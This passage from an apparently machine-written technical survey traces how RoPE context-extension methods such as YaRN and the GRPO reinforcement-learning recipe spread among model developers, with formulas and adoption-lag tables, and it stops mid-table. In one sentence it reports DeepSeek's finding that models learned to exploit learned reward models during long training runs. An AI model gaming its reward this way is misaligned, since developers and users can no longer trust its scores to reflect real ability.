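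As with MLA, the measured lag depends heavily on the start date. Xiaomi's lag is 13 months from Meta's paper but only five from V3, the model that proved the technique at full size. The count could start even earlier, because Gloeckle and colleagues at Meta credit a 2020 paper by Qi and colleagues with earlier work on the idea.

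## How did hobbyists' methods for longer context reach the major laboratories?

Several methods that open developers use to lengthen a model's context, the number of tokens it can process at once, started on Reddit and GitHub. In the summer of 2023, pseudonymous users worked out how to modify rotary position embedding (RoPE) so that Meta's Llama could process texts several times longer than those it was trained on. Alibaba used one of these methods in a released model about two months later. DeepSeek, Moonshot and OpenAI have since used a successor called YaRN.

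### Why RoPE fails beyond the training length

RoPE divides each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as a point on a plane, which it rotates around the origin. A head with D = 128 numbers has 64 pairs, numbered from d = 0 to d = 63. For a token at position m, RoPE rotates pair d by the angle m · θ(d), where

θ(d) = b^(−2d/D)

and b is a constant called the base, originally 10,000. Pair d therefore completes a full turn every 2π/θ(d) tokens. The fastest pair needs 6.3 tokens for a turn and the slowest about 54,400.

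Meta trained the first Llama models on sequences of 2,048 tokens. Over that length, 41 of the 64 pairs complete at least one turn, so the model learns to handle them at every angle. The slowest pair covers less than 4% of a turn. In a longer text, the slow pairs reach angles that the model did not process in training.

The attention score between two tokens is in effect a sum of 64 waves of different lengths. Training makes the waves add up to sensible scores at distances of up to 2,048 tokens, but nothing controls their sum beyond that. In the Meta paper *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* (2023), Chen, Wong and colleagues fitted such a sum to random points. The sum stayed roughly between −1 and 1 within the training length and exceeded 8,000 outside it. Llama 7B failed just as abruptly, with its perplexity on books rising from 7.2 at 2,048 tokens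 to above 1,000 at 4,096.

Further training on longer texts helped very little on its own. After more than 10,000 training steps, the model's usable context length had grown only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens.

### Position interpolation, discovered twice

In June 2023, a Reddit user called kaiokendev described a simple solution in a blog post. If the model can handle positions 0 to 2,047, the software can squeeze the positions of a longer text into that range. To extend the context from L tokens to L′, it replaces each position m with

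m / s, where s = L′/L.

Kaiokendev extended Llama's context from about 2,000 tokens to 8,000 by dividing each token's position by four, so that the token at position 8,000 is treated as if it were at position 2,000. Neighbouring tokens are then a quarter of a position apart, and RoPE can rotate by a fraction of a position as easily as by a whole one.

Meta published the same method on 27 June under the name position interpolation. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the blog post as "concurrent work" and say they heard of it right before releasing their paper. They add that people on Reddit and GitHub had already picked up the idea, and that it seemed to work with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. Meta's team had tested four model sizes, up to 65 billion parameters, on up to 128 chips, so it had probably started before the blog post appeared. This looks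 like independent discovery rather than adoption.

Meta's paper provided much better evidence than the blog post had. After 1,000 training steps, Llama 7B could process 32,768 tokens with a perplexity of 6.77, lower than the original model's at 2,048. Even with no training, interpolation to 8,192 tokens kept perplexity below 20. Chen and colleagues also proved that the bound on error is about 600 times smaller for interpolating between known positions than for extrapolating beyond them.

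### Changing the base of the rotation

Position interpolation slows every pair's rotation by the same factor. The model uses the fast pairs to tell nearby tokens apart, and this becomes harder because two neighbours now differ by only a fraction of the usual angle.

At about the end of June, another Reddit user, bloc97, proposed changing the base instead:

b′ = b · s^(D/(D−2)).

For a head dimension of 128, a base of 10,000 and a fourfold extension, this gives

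b′ = 10,000 × 4^(128/126) ≈ 40,890.

The exponent makes the slowest pair turn at exactly a quarter of its original speed and leaves the fastest pair unchanged. Bloc97 called the method "NTK-aware" after neural tangent kernel theory, which suggests that networks struggle to learn fine detail when their inputs lack high-frequency components.

A third user, emozilla, soon improved it in another Reddit post. A fixed s changes the rotation even in short texts that the model could already handle. In emozilla's "dynamic" version, the software recalculates s as the text grows:

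s = max(1, current length / L).

The model then uses the original RoPE for short texts. The software has to store keys before rotating them, because every new value of s changes the rotation of all earlier tokens.

### From by-parts scaling to YaRN

In a blog post for EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, YaRN's developers report that the NTK-aware method outperformed position interpolation on models without fine-tuning but did worse after fine-tuning. They first posted a remedy, "by-parts" scaling, as a proposed code change on GitHub.

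By-parts scaling treats each pair according to r, the number of turns it completes within the original training length. Pairs that turn many times keep their speed, pairs that never complete a turn slow down by the full factor s, and those in between get a mixture:

θ′ = (1 − γ) · θ/s + γ · θ.

Here γ is 0 if r is below α, 1 if r is above β, and (r − α)/(β − α) otherwise. For Llama, α = 1 and β = 32 worked well. The table applies the three methods to a fourfold extension from 2,048 tokens. The last three columns show how many times more slowly each pair turns.

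| Pair | Tokens per turn in the original | Position interpolation | NTK-aware | By-parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 63 | 4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 32 | 628 | 4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 48 | 6,283 | 4 | 2.9 | 4 |
| 63 | 54,410 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The NTK-aware method can rotate a pair to angles that the model never saw in training. Pair 48, for example, completes only a third of a turn during training. The change of base slows it by a factor of 2.9, so at position 8,192 it has the angle it would originally have had at about position 2,850, which is outside the trained range. By-parts scaling slows it by the full factor of 4, which keeps its angle within that range.

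Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, combined by-parts scaling with a second change at the end of August. They divided the attention scores by a "temperature" t, with

√(1/t) = 0.1 · ln(s) + 1.

When the context is extended fourfold, the formula makes every attention score about 30% larger, which concentrates attention on the best-matching tokens. This probably helps by offsetting attention's tendency to spread out over a longer text. Peng and colleagues found the formula by experiment on Llama models. The software can build the extra factor into the rotation, so the attention code doesn't have to change.

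Bowen Peng and Jeffrey Quesnelle posted as bloc97 and emozilla, respectively. Quesnelle had earlier invited kaiokendev to write a paper about interpolation. In a Hugging Face message titled *Work on a paper*, Quesnelle called it "novel but intuitively understandable in retrospect" and preferred not to publish anything without kaiokendev as an author. Kaiokendev is not among YaRN's four authors, but the paper credits the original blog post, the Reddit posts and the GitHub proposal.

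### How well YaRN worked

Peng and colleagues extended Llama 2's context from 4,096 tokens to 65,536 with 400 training steps, then to 131,072 with another 200. The second stage still used texts of 65,536 tokens, so the model learned to process texts twice as long as any in its fine-tuning. On ten long documents, the 7-billion-parameter model's perplexity fell from 3.56 with 8,192 tokens of context to 2.37 with 131,072, which suggests that it made some use of the distant text.

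The full extension took 384 chip-hours, whereas Meta's interpolation of Llama 7B had taken 640 chip-hours to reach a context of only 16,384 tokens. Peng and colleagues claimed that YaRN needed a tenth as many training tokens and 40% as many training steps as earlier methods.

The YaRN paper also claimed that the method had "no downsides", which its results don't quite support. The next table shows scores on ordinary short tasks after a sixteenfold context extension of the first Llama 7B.

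| Method | MMLU (general knowledge) | HellaSwag (common sense) | ARC (science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7 | 77.8 | 51.0 |
| Position interpolation | 25.9 | 70.2 | 44.8 |
| NTK-aware | 27.7 | 73.9 | 47.4 |
| By-parts | 32.7 | 76.6 | 48.5 |
| YaRN | 30.0 | 77.2 | 48.1 |

Position interpolation reduced the MMLU score almost to the 25% that guessing would give. YaRN did much less harm, but by-parts scaling without the temperature did better than YaRN on two of the three tests. The losses were smaller with Llama 2, whose MMLU score fell from 43.8 to 41.7 after its context was extended to 131,072 tokens.

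### Uptake from Qwen to OLMo 3

The table shows when some larger developers used these methods. Each lag is the number of calendar months since June 2023 for the change of base, July 2023 for by-parts scaling and August 2023 for YaRN.

| Model | Developer | Date | Method | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | Alibaba | August 2023 | Dynamic NTK-aware | 2 |
| Code Llama | Meta | August 2023 | Larger base | 2 |
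| TeleChat | China Telecom | January 2024 | Dynamic NTK-aware | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | DeepSeek | May 2024 | YaRN | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta | July 2024 | Larger base and a form of by-parts | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 | Alibaba | September 2024 | Larger base and YaRN | 13 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025 | YaRN | 23 |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | August 2025 | YaRN | 24 |
| OLMo 3 | Allen Institute | November 2025 | YaRN in some layers | 27 |

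Qwen-7B's lag of two months is shorter than the time before the first outside developer adopted MLA (four months) or DSA (five). Alibaba also gave the clearest credit to a hobbyist. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) cites bloc97 for NTK-aware interpolation and describes the dynamic version as a "trivial extension". Alibaba combined the dynamic version with window attention and a step that rescales attention scores as the text gets longer. China Telecom used a similar method, and its *TeleChat Technical Report* (2024) also cites bloc97 and reports a context of more than 96,000 tokens.

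It is less clear whether Meta got the idea from hobbyists. *Code Llama* (2023) reports that Meta raised the RoPE base from 10,000 to 1,000,000 and fine-tuned on sequences of 16,384 tokens. According to the paper, a larger base makes attention scores decay less with distance, so distant tokens can contribute more. Peng and colleagues classify this as NTK-aware scaling under another name, "adjusted base frequency". But Meta chose a round number instead of calculating the base from bloc97's formula, and its researchers were already working on RoPE, so they may have found the idea independently.

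The 2025 survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* still uses Meta's abbreviation, ABF, for the larger bases in Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and a long-context version of MiniCPM. It also lists Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, a 2025 model, as using NTK-aware scaling, two years after the method was posted on Reddit.

Developers had already released models with the earlier methods by the time Peng and colleagues presented *YaRN* at ICLR in 2024. The paper then became the usual source to cite. DeepSeek, Moonshot and OpenAI all name YaRN in their reports, which points readers to the conference paper rather than the forum posts it drew on. Llama 3.1 doesn't use the name, but its released settings follow the by-parts formula with s = 8, α = 1 and β = 4.

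YaRN suited DeepSeek's attention design, MLA, particularly well. MLA stores positional information in a small, separate key, so DeepSeek had to rescale only that key and could leave the compressed vectors unchanged. For V3, DeepSeek used YaRN to extend the context from 4,096 tokens to 32,768 and then to 131,072, training for 1,000 steps at each stage.

The long lags at the bottom of the table mostly reflect when developers released open models. OpenAI, for example, released no open-weight language model between GPT-2 in 2019 and gpt-oss, so its 24-month lag is not evidence that it hesitated to adopt YaRN.

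### Why the methods spread within weeks

The methods needed very little code. Hugging Face added a `rope_scaling` setting to its transformers library in a code change titled *Llama/GPTNeoX*, which implements position interpolation with a single new line that divides the positions by the scaling factor. Comments in the code credit kaiokendev, bloc97 and emozilla, and the documentation refers readers to a Reddit thread for an explanation. Users could then turn on the method by editing the model's configuration file.

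Trying a method also took little compute because it added no weights and left the existing ones usable. The dynamic version needed no training. Anyone could download a small Llama model, change the setting and measure perplexity on a long text with a single machine. Many people were using the same model and hitting the same 2,048-token limit, so they could easily check each other's results.

Work on llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, shows how quickly these methods spread. In *llama*, a proposed change to the program, cebtenzzre (2023) had by-parts scaling ready for review on 21 July, less than a month after Meta's paper on interpolation. On 31 August, cebtenzzre noted that the YaRN paper was out, and five days later renamed the proposal after it.

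Quick tests could mislead. When cebtenzzre compared the methods without fine-tuning, NTK-aware scaling had the best perplexity, at 7.03, against 9.24 for by-parts scaling and 10.39 for position interpolation. After fine-tuning, however, NTK-aware scaling does worse than the other two. Cebtenzzre pointed out that fine-tuned models were far better anyway. The fast, informal testing worked partly because people kept posting corrections.

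A method that was awkward to run could fail to spread despite good results on a blog. Su, the inventor of RoPE, published an alternative called ReRoPE. In his tests without fine-tuning, it handled longer texts much better than NTK-aware scaling, but it made the model considerably slower. Peng and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it needed two passes of attention and didn't work with FlashAttention 2, a widely used program for computing attention quickly. None of the models in the table above uses it.

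### Long context in 2026

Developers now often plan for long texts before they finish pretraining. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* derives a minimum RoPE base for any context length and finds that the limit applies in pretraining as well as fine-tuning. A developer can therefore choose a large enough base at the start, but must still train the model on some long texts.

Users also continue to extend finished models without training them. The survey lists YaRN for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, whereas *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) describes both as lacking native YaRN support. Both can be right if YaRN is an option that users switch on when they run the model. *Jet-Long* calls extension without training the dominant way to deploy open-weight models on long texts. Its own method uses unmodified RoPE for nearby tokens. For distant tokens,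 it uses a scaling factor that adapts to the current length, which builds on the same idea as emozilla's dynamic scaling.

Developers also no longer stretch RoPE in every layer. Sliding-window layers never handle token distances beyond those in training, so they can keep the original RoPE. The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 uses sliding windows in 24 of its 32 layers and applies YaRN, with a scaling factor of 8, only to the other eight. Its context is about 64,000 tokens.

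The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), from the software company JetBrains, traces the practice of adjusting RoPE only in the full-attention layers to Google's Gemma 3, which used position interpolation, and then to OLMo 3. JetBrains tested this approach before extending Mellum 2 from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens. Using YaRN only in those layers worked better than raising RoPE's base in every layer. With RoPE unchanged, the model's performance collapsed beyond about 32,000 tokens.

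Some developers have gone further and removed position encoding from the global layers, which attend to the whole text. This design is known as NoPE. Moonshot used it in Kimi Linear, the model it later scaled up into Kimi K3. Arcee's Trinity Large also uses it, alongside sliding-window layers with RoPE. The global layers can still get information about word order from the layers around them, which mix each token's vector with those of its neighbours. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (2026) studies this effect. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026) compares several such combinations in models of 376 million and 776 million parameters, far smaller than the models developers release.

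Developers may even be able to remove RoPE from a finished model. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, argues that a model needs RoPE to train well, but that RoPE later prevents it from handling longer texts. Its method, DroPE, therefore trains a model with RoPE and then drops it. A layer without RoPE has no rotation frequencies to rescale, so it needs neither YaRN nor the methods before it.

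## How did GRPO and reasoning training spread after DeepSeek-R1?

DeepSeek published its reinforcement-learning method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in February 2024, but few other developers used it for almost a year. Its use spread after DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO, on 20 January 2025. Researchers elsewhere put a small reproduction online within four days, and Alibaba used GRPO in its flagship Qwen3 within about three months. But several teams got similar results with other algorithms, so GRPO itself was probably not the main thing developers learned from R1.

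### How GRPO scores an answer

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. A high score may only mean that the question was easy, so GRPO decides how much to change the model by comparing each answer's score with the scores of other answers to the same question.

As *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes it, the model first writes a group of G answers to one question, and each answer i receives a reward rᵢ. The software then computes the answer's "advantage", which measures how much better it did than the rest of the group:

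Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r).

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a question and two are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. If only one of the eight were correct, its advantage would be 2.65, so rare successes get more weight. If all eight were correct or all eight were wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

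Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. Training then raises or lowers the token's probability, but only within limits. If ρ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, GRPO maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A) − β D,

averaged over the tokens in each answer and then over the group. The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a common choice, a token in a correct answer earns nothing more once it is 1.2 times as likely as before. This prevents a few lucky answers from changing the model too much in one step.

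The last term penalises drift away from an earlier copy of the model, called the reference model. DeepSeek estimates the drift as

D = u − log u − 1,

where u is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the current one. D is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

### What GRPO removes from PPO

GRPO simplifies proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method that uses the same clipped ratio. PPO computes its advantages using a second network, the value model, which predicts the reward an unfinished answer will eventually earn. The value model is usually about as large as the model being trained, so it takes a lot of memory and computation.

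PPO's value model is hard to train because the reward normally arrives only at the end of an answer, and a reasoning model may later reject what it wrote at the beginning, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) points out. GRPO avoids this problem by using the average reward for a group of answers to the same question as its baseline. But it often needs far more answers per question than PPO does, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

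DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on mathematics problems with a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO has a setting, λ, that controls how much it relies on the value model's predictions. With λ at its usual value of 0.95, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO, but with λ at 1.0 it came close. On this evidence, GRPO needs less compute and is easier to tune, but it doesn't produce a much better model.

### Slight uptake before R1

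The first easily documented use of GRPO outside DeepSeek came in September 2024, seven months after DeepSeekMath. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) reports that Alibaba trained its mathematics models with GRPO after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). The rewards came partly from another language model that Alibaba had trained to judge solutions. DeepSeek also used GRPO in its later models, including V2 and V3.

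GRPO took seven months to be used outside DeepSeek, compared with four for MLA, even though a developer can try GRPO without pretraining a new model. DeepSeek's early results with GRPO were modest, raising a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. Developers who wanted to tune a model to human preferences also had simpler methods that didn't need reinforcement learning.

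Both GRPO and checkable rewards were public before R1, and some developers were already using checkable rewards without GRPO. In November 2024, for example, the Allen Institute released Tülu 3, which it had trained with PPO and rewards for answers that a program could check, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

### What changed between DeepSeekMath and R1

R1-Zero, the experimental model that preceded R1, combined GRPO with checkable rewards at a much larger scale. The table compares it with DeepSeek's first GRPO model.

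| | DeepSeekMath-RL | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 671 billion |
| Starting point | Model fine-tuned on example solutions | Base model |
| Source of reward | Learned reward model | Rules that check the answer and its format |
| Answers per question | 64 | 16 |
| Longest answer | 1,024 tokens | 32,768 tokens, later 65,536 |
| Drift penalty, β | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| Main result | MATH: 46.8% to 51.7% | AIME 2024: 15.6% to 77.9% |

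AIME is an American high-school mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers, so a program can check them. DeepSeek checked programming answers by running tests. It avoided learned reward models for reasoning because, in its experience, models learned to exploit them during long training runs.

R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches, although DeepSeek had given it no examples of this. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek began R1's training with a few thousand readable examples and alternated reinforcement learning with supervised training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that DeepSeek used learned reward models only in the last stage, when the model could already reason well.

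Many of the settings in the table come from an expanded version of the R1 report, which DeepSeek published months after the model, so the first outsiders to reproduce R1 had to find their own settings.

### The first reproductions

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had put *TinyZero*, a small reproduction, online by 24 January 2025. They used Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, because a few lines of code can check the answer. The example in their instructions trains a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on two chips. They worked this fast partly because the open-source library veRL already handled the reinforcement learning.

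Hugging Face had begun a more ambitious effort by 28 January, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face wants to reverse-engineer DeepSeek’s R1 reasoning model* (2025). Its Open-R1 project aimed to rebuild and publish everything DeepSeek had not released. Tunstall (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 and the Rise of Open Large Reasoning Models*, listed the training code, the data and the verifiers (programs that check answers) among the missing parts.

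After one week, Hugging Face's *Open-R1* update reported that the team could match DeepSeek's published scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. This confirmed that DeepSeek's models performed as claimed, but the team had not yet reproduced the training. A week later, the *Open R1* (2025) update announced a dataset of 220,000 mathematics problems, each with two to four of R1's reasoning traces. The dataset was for training other models on those traces, which is a different method from reinforcement learning.

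Hugging Face also added GRPO to TRL, its post-training library, before the end of January. Developers could then use the method without implementing it themselves, much as they could turn on RoPE scaling with one setting.

### What the open studies added

DeepSeek applied R1-Zero's method to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, a base model that anyone could download, and reached 47% on AIME 2024. In early 2025, researchers tried to beat this score in two studies that started from the same model.

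One was Open-Reasoner-Zero, by researchers at StepFun and Tsinghua University. They reached about 48% in a tenth of the training steps using ordinary PPO, with λ set to 1 and no drift penalty. PPO's value model therefore required extra computation but did not prevent this result.

The other study, DAPO, came from ByteDance and Tsinghua in March 2025. According to *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026), it scored 50 on AIME 2024 with half the training steps of the previous best method. DAPO's developers had got only 30 with plain GRPO, so the published formula was not enough to match DeepSeek's result. They removed the drift penalty and made four other changes, which *APPO* (2026) lists as follows:

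- **Clip-Higher** raises the upper limit on ρ. With a limit of 1.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% in one update, whereas one at 90% has almost no effective limit. Raising the limit helps the model to explore unlikely ideas.
- **Dynamic sampling** discards questions whose answers are all correct or all wrong, since their advantages are zero.
- **Token-level loss** gives every token in the group the same weight. In GRPO every answer has the same weight, so a token in a 1,000-token answer counts for a tenth as much as one in a 100-token answer.
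- **Overlong reward shaping** reduces the penalty's noise when an answer reaches the length limit before the model has finished.

In the DAPO team's own tests, dynamic sampling alone added the last eight points. The team published its code and data, which made the study more useful to others than just a description of the four changes.

Later that March, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified two biases in GRPO. Dividing by each answer's length means that a long wrong answer is penalized less per token than a short one, which can teach a model to make its wrong answers longer. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard. Their version, Dr. GRPO, drops both divisions. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) later linked all three methods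 through the group's standard deviation. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO doesn't, and DAPO discards the groups in which it is zero.

### From QwQ-32B to OLMo 3

The table shows how some larger developers trained their reasoning models after R1. Lags are in calendar months.

| Model | Developer | Date | Algorithm | Months after R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Alibaba | March 2025 | Not disclosed | 2 |
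| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | April 2025 | GRPO | 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Microsoft | April 2025 | GRPO | 3 |
| MiMo-7B | Xiaomi | May 2025 | GRPO with changes from DAPO | 4 |
| Magistral | Mistral | June 2025 | GRPO with changes from DAPO | 5 |
| MiniMax-M1 | MiniMax | June 2025 | CISPO | 5 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025 | Moonshot's own method | 6 |
| OLMo 3 | Allen Institute | November 2025 | GRPO with changes from DAPO and Dr. GRPO | 10 |

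The lag for QwQ-32B depends on what counts as adoption. Alibaba said it trained the model with rewards from an answer checker and a code-execution server, but did not name the algorithm. The release therefore counts as adopting the approach two months after R1, but not as a confirmed use of GRPO. Alibaba had released a preview of QwQ in November 2024, two months before R1, so it was already working on reasoning models.

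Qwen3-235B is the first flagship in the table from another developer that is known to have used GRPO. It came out three months after R1 and 14 months after DeepSeekMath. The first outside flagship with MLA also came out 14 months after DeepSeek-V2. Alibaba used only 3,995 problems for the GRPO stage, and the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 70.1% to 85.1% in 170 training steps. Alibaba used so few problems partly because earlier training had already taught the model to write long solutions.

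DAPO's changes spread even faster. Xiaomi used some of them in MiMo-7B about two months after the paper, and Mistral used a similar set in Magistral a month later. Both dropped the drift penalty. By late 2025, researchers often called the modified version simply GRPO. *AgentMath* (2025), for example, calls its algorithm GRPO but follows DAPO in dropping the penalty and using Clip-Higher. A count of GRPO adopters therefore covers several slightly different algorithms, as do counts for DSA and MTP.

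### GSPO and CISPO

MiniMax and Alibaba soon replaced parts of GRPO that had caused them trouble. MiniMax introduced CISPO with its M1 model in June 2025. In GRPO, a token that reaches the clipping limit no longer contributes to the update. MiniMax found that this often excluded rare words such as "wait" and "however" that a model uses when it starts to reconsider its answer. CISPO caps the token's weight instead, so the token still contributes.

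A month later, Alibaba published group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), only three months after Qwen3. GSPO replaces the separate ratio for each token with one ratio for the whole answer:

s = (π_new(y) / π_old(y))^(1/|y|),

where π_new(y) and π_old(y) are the probabilities of the complete answer y under the new and old versions of the model, and |y| is its length in tokens. This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. If one token in a 1,000-token answer becomes four times as likely and the others don't change, s rises by only about 0.14%.

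The change is particularly useful for mixture-of-experts models, where a small update to the weights can make the router send a token to different experts and abruptly change the token's probability. DeepSeek's "Keep Routing" step addresses the same problem by reusing the original choice of experts. Alibaba used a similar step until GSPO made it unnecessary.

### The algorithm, the reward or the knowledge that it works

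Three things could have spread after R1: GRPO, the use of checkable rewards, and the knowledge that large-scale training with such rewards can produce a strong reasoning model.

The case for GRPO itself is the weakest. Moonshot released its report on Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model with results close to those of OpenAI's o1, on the same day as R1, so it could not have copied R1. Moonshot used a different algorithm, based on mirror descent, and kept it for Kimi K2. Like GRPO, the algorithm sampled several answers to each question and compared each reward with the average, but it didn't divide by the standard deviation, and it controlled drift with a squared penalty instead of clipping. Open-Reasoner-Zero's success with PPO also weakens the case for GRPO, as does the ease with which MiniMax and Alibaba moved to CISPO and GSPO.

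Kimi k1.5 and R1 were both trained without a value model. Omitting the value model may therefore matter more than the rest of GRPO's formula, mainly because it saves memory and tuning.

Checkable rewards are a better candidate than GRPO for explaining the spread of reasoning training, since nearly all the reasoning models in the table used them. But Tülu 3 had used them before R1 without setting off a similar wave of releases. R1 added evidence that these rewards could produce most of the improvement in reasoning, given a strong base model, long answers and thousands of training steps. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the result to "hard reasoning questions, a reliable verifier, and sufficient computational resources", and does not include GRPO in that explanation.

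OpenAI's o1 had already provided evidence that reinforcement learning could produce a strong reasoning model, but outsiders didn't know whether the method also needed other parts, such as a search through many partial solutions or a model that scored every step. DeepSeek showed that these parts were unnecessary, so other teams didn't have to test them. That probably saved those teams more time than the GRPO formula did.

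GRPO nevertheless became the usual choice. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) attributes GRPO's popularity to its efficiency and R1's success. Teams trying to reproduce R1 had reason to start with DeepSeek's algorithm, and library support made it the easiest option.

### How much of the gain came from the base model

Most early reproductions, including TinyZero, Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO, started from Qwen2.5. This raised doubts about how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning rather than from Alibaba's pretraining. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 base models answered questions well even without the usual dialogue format, as if they had already been trained on questions and answers. DeepSeek-V3's base model also sometimes reconsidered its answers before any reinforcement learning.

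In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but gave out rewards at random. The model's score on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when rewards were correct. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models. Qwen2.5-Math often solves problems by writing Python code, and training with random rewards made it do this more often. This suggests that the training brought out an existing behavior rather than teaching a new skill.

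In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed a simpler explanation, that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had probably seen many MATH-500 problems in pretraining. Given the first 60% of a problem, the model reproduced the rest word for word more than half the time. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards improved its performance. These results weaken the claim that the reward hardly matters. They also mean that many early MATH-500 scores overstate what reinforcement learning achieved.

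Researchers also disagree about whether the training adds any new ability. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, gave models many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models solved more problems with hundreds. On this view, reinforcement learning helps a model find good answers more reliably but doesn't enable it to solve new problems. NVIDIA researchers replied in *ProRL* (2025) that most such training runs are too short. After much longer training on more varied tasks, their model solved some problems that its base model failed on every attempt.

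*DeepSeek-R1* accepts part of the criticism. It acknowledges that V3's pretraining data contained a large amount of reasoning, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, and that this helped the base model produce plausible solutions. But memorised answers can't explain the whole gain. V3's data ended in July 2024, before that year's Chinese high-school mathematics olympiad. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on the olympiad's problems, while the ordinary version of V3, which shares its base model, scored 43.2%.

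The approach also worked on models from other families. Meta's SWE-RL used GRPO to train a Llama model to repair software, with a simple rule that compared the model's changes with the real ones. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), the trained model fixed 41.0% of the problems in a human-verified version of SWE-bench, a test based on real software faults. Mistral trained Magistral from its own model without using another reasoning model's outputs.

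A quick reproduction on Qwen2.5 doesn't show that every developer could have done the same with its own model. A developer with a weaker base model might have needed to prepare new pretraining data and train on it first, and its measured adoption lag would include that time.

### Reinforcement learning in 2026

GRPO and its variants remain common among open developers. Z.ai used GRPO for GLM-5 in February 2026, but without the drift penalty and with a filter that ignores tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the software that generates the answers and the software that updates the model. MiniMax continued to use CISPO for M2.5. Alibaba's researchers have proposed SAPO, which replaces clipping with a gradual reduction in each token's weight. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* links SAPO to the training of Qwen3-VL, a model that also processes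 images.

Libraries reflect the same shift. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* announcement lists GRPO among the library's stable methods, along with RLOO, which also compares answers to the same question. The *TRL* documentation marks PPO, the standard method only a few years earlier, as experimental. A team that starts with TRL today is therefore likely to use a method without a value model.

A developer's choice of variant may not matter much. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with three variants and tested the resulting models on open-ended questions, which no simple program can mark.

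| Algorithm | HealthBench (medical conversations) | LLMEval | HealthBench with improved rewards and guidance | LLMEval with improved rewards and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSPO | 44.26 | 50.22 | 48.47 | 51.57 |
| DAPO | 45.20 | 51.27 | 46.70 | 53.37 |
| CISPO | 42.35 | 49.33 | 46.63 | 51.87 |

The three algorithms were within three points of each other on both tests. The paper's own method, which adapts the rewards to what the model can already do and gives it more detailed feedback, raised every score by 1.35 to 4.28 points. These results come from one small model, and an algorithm's stability may matter more in long training runs on large mixture-of-experts models, which Alibaba designed GSPO to stabilize.

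## Why do post-training recipes spread faster than architecture changes?

Post-training recipes have spread faster than architecture changes only after someone has shown that they work. GRPO and MLA both took 14 months from publication to reach another developer's flagship model. When measured from the first leading model to use each technique, reasoning training took three months and MLA took seven. Cheaper trials and more frequent releases probably explain most of that gap, but they speed up adoption only once developers have a reason to try a recipe.

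### Comparing lags to flagship use

The table gives the first flagship from another developer to use each technique. The last column counts instead from the first leading model to demonstrate the technique, which was DeepSeek-V3 for the first three rows, V3.2-Exp for DSA, and R1 for reasoning training.

| Technique | First outside flagship | Months after publication | Months after a leading model |
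|---|---|---|---|
| MLA | Kimi K2, July 2025 | 14 | 7 |
| Many small experts | Qwen3-235B, April 2025 | 15 | 4 |
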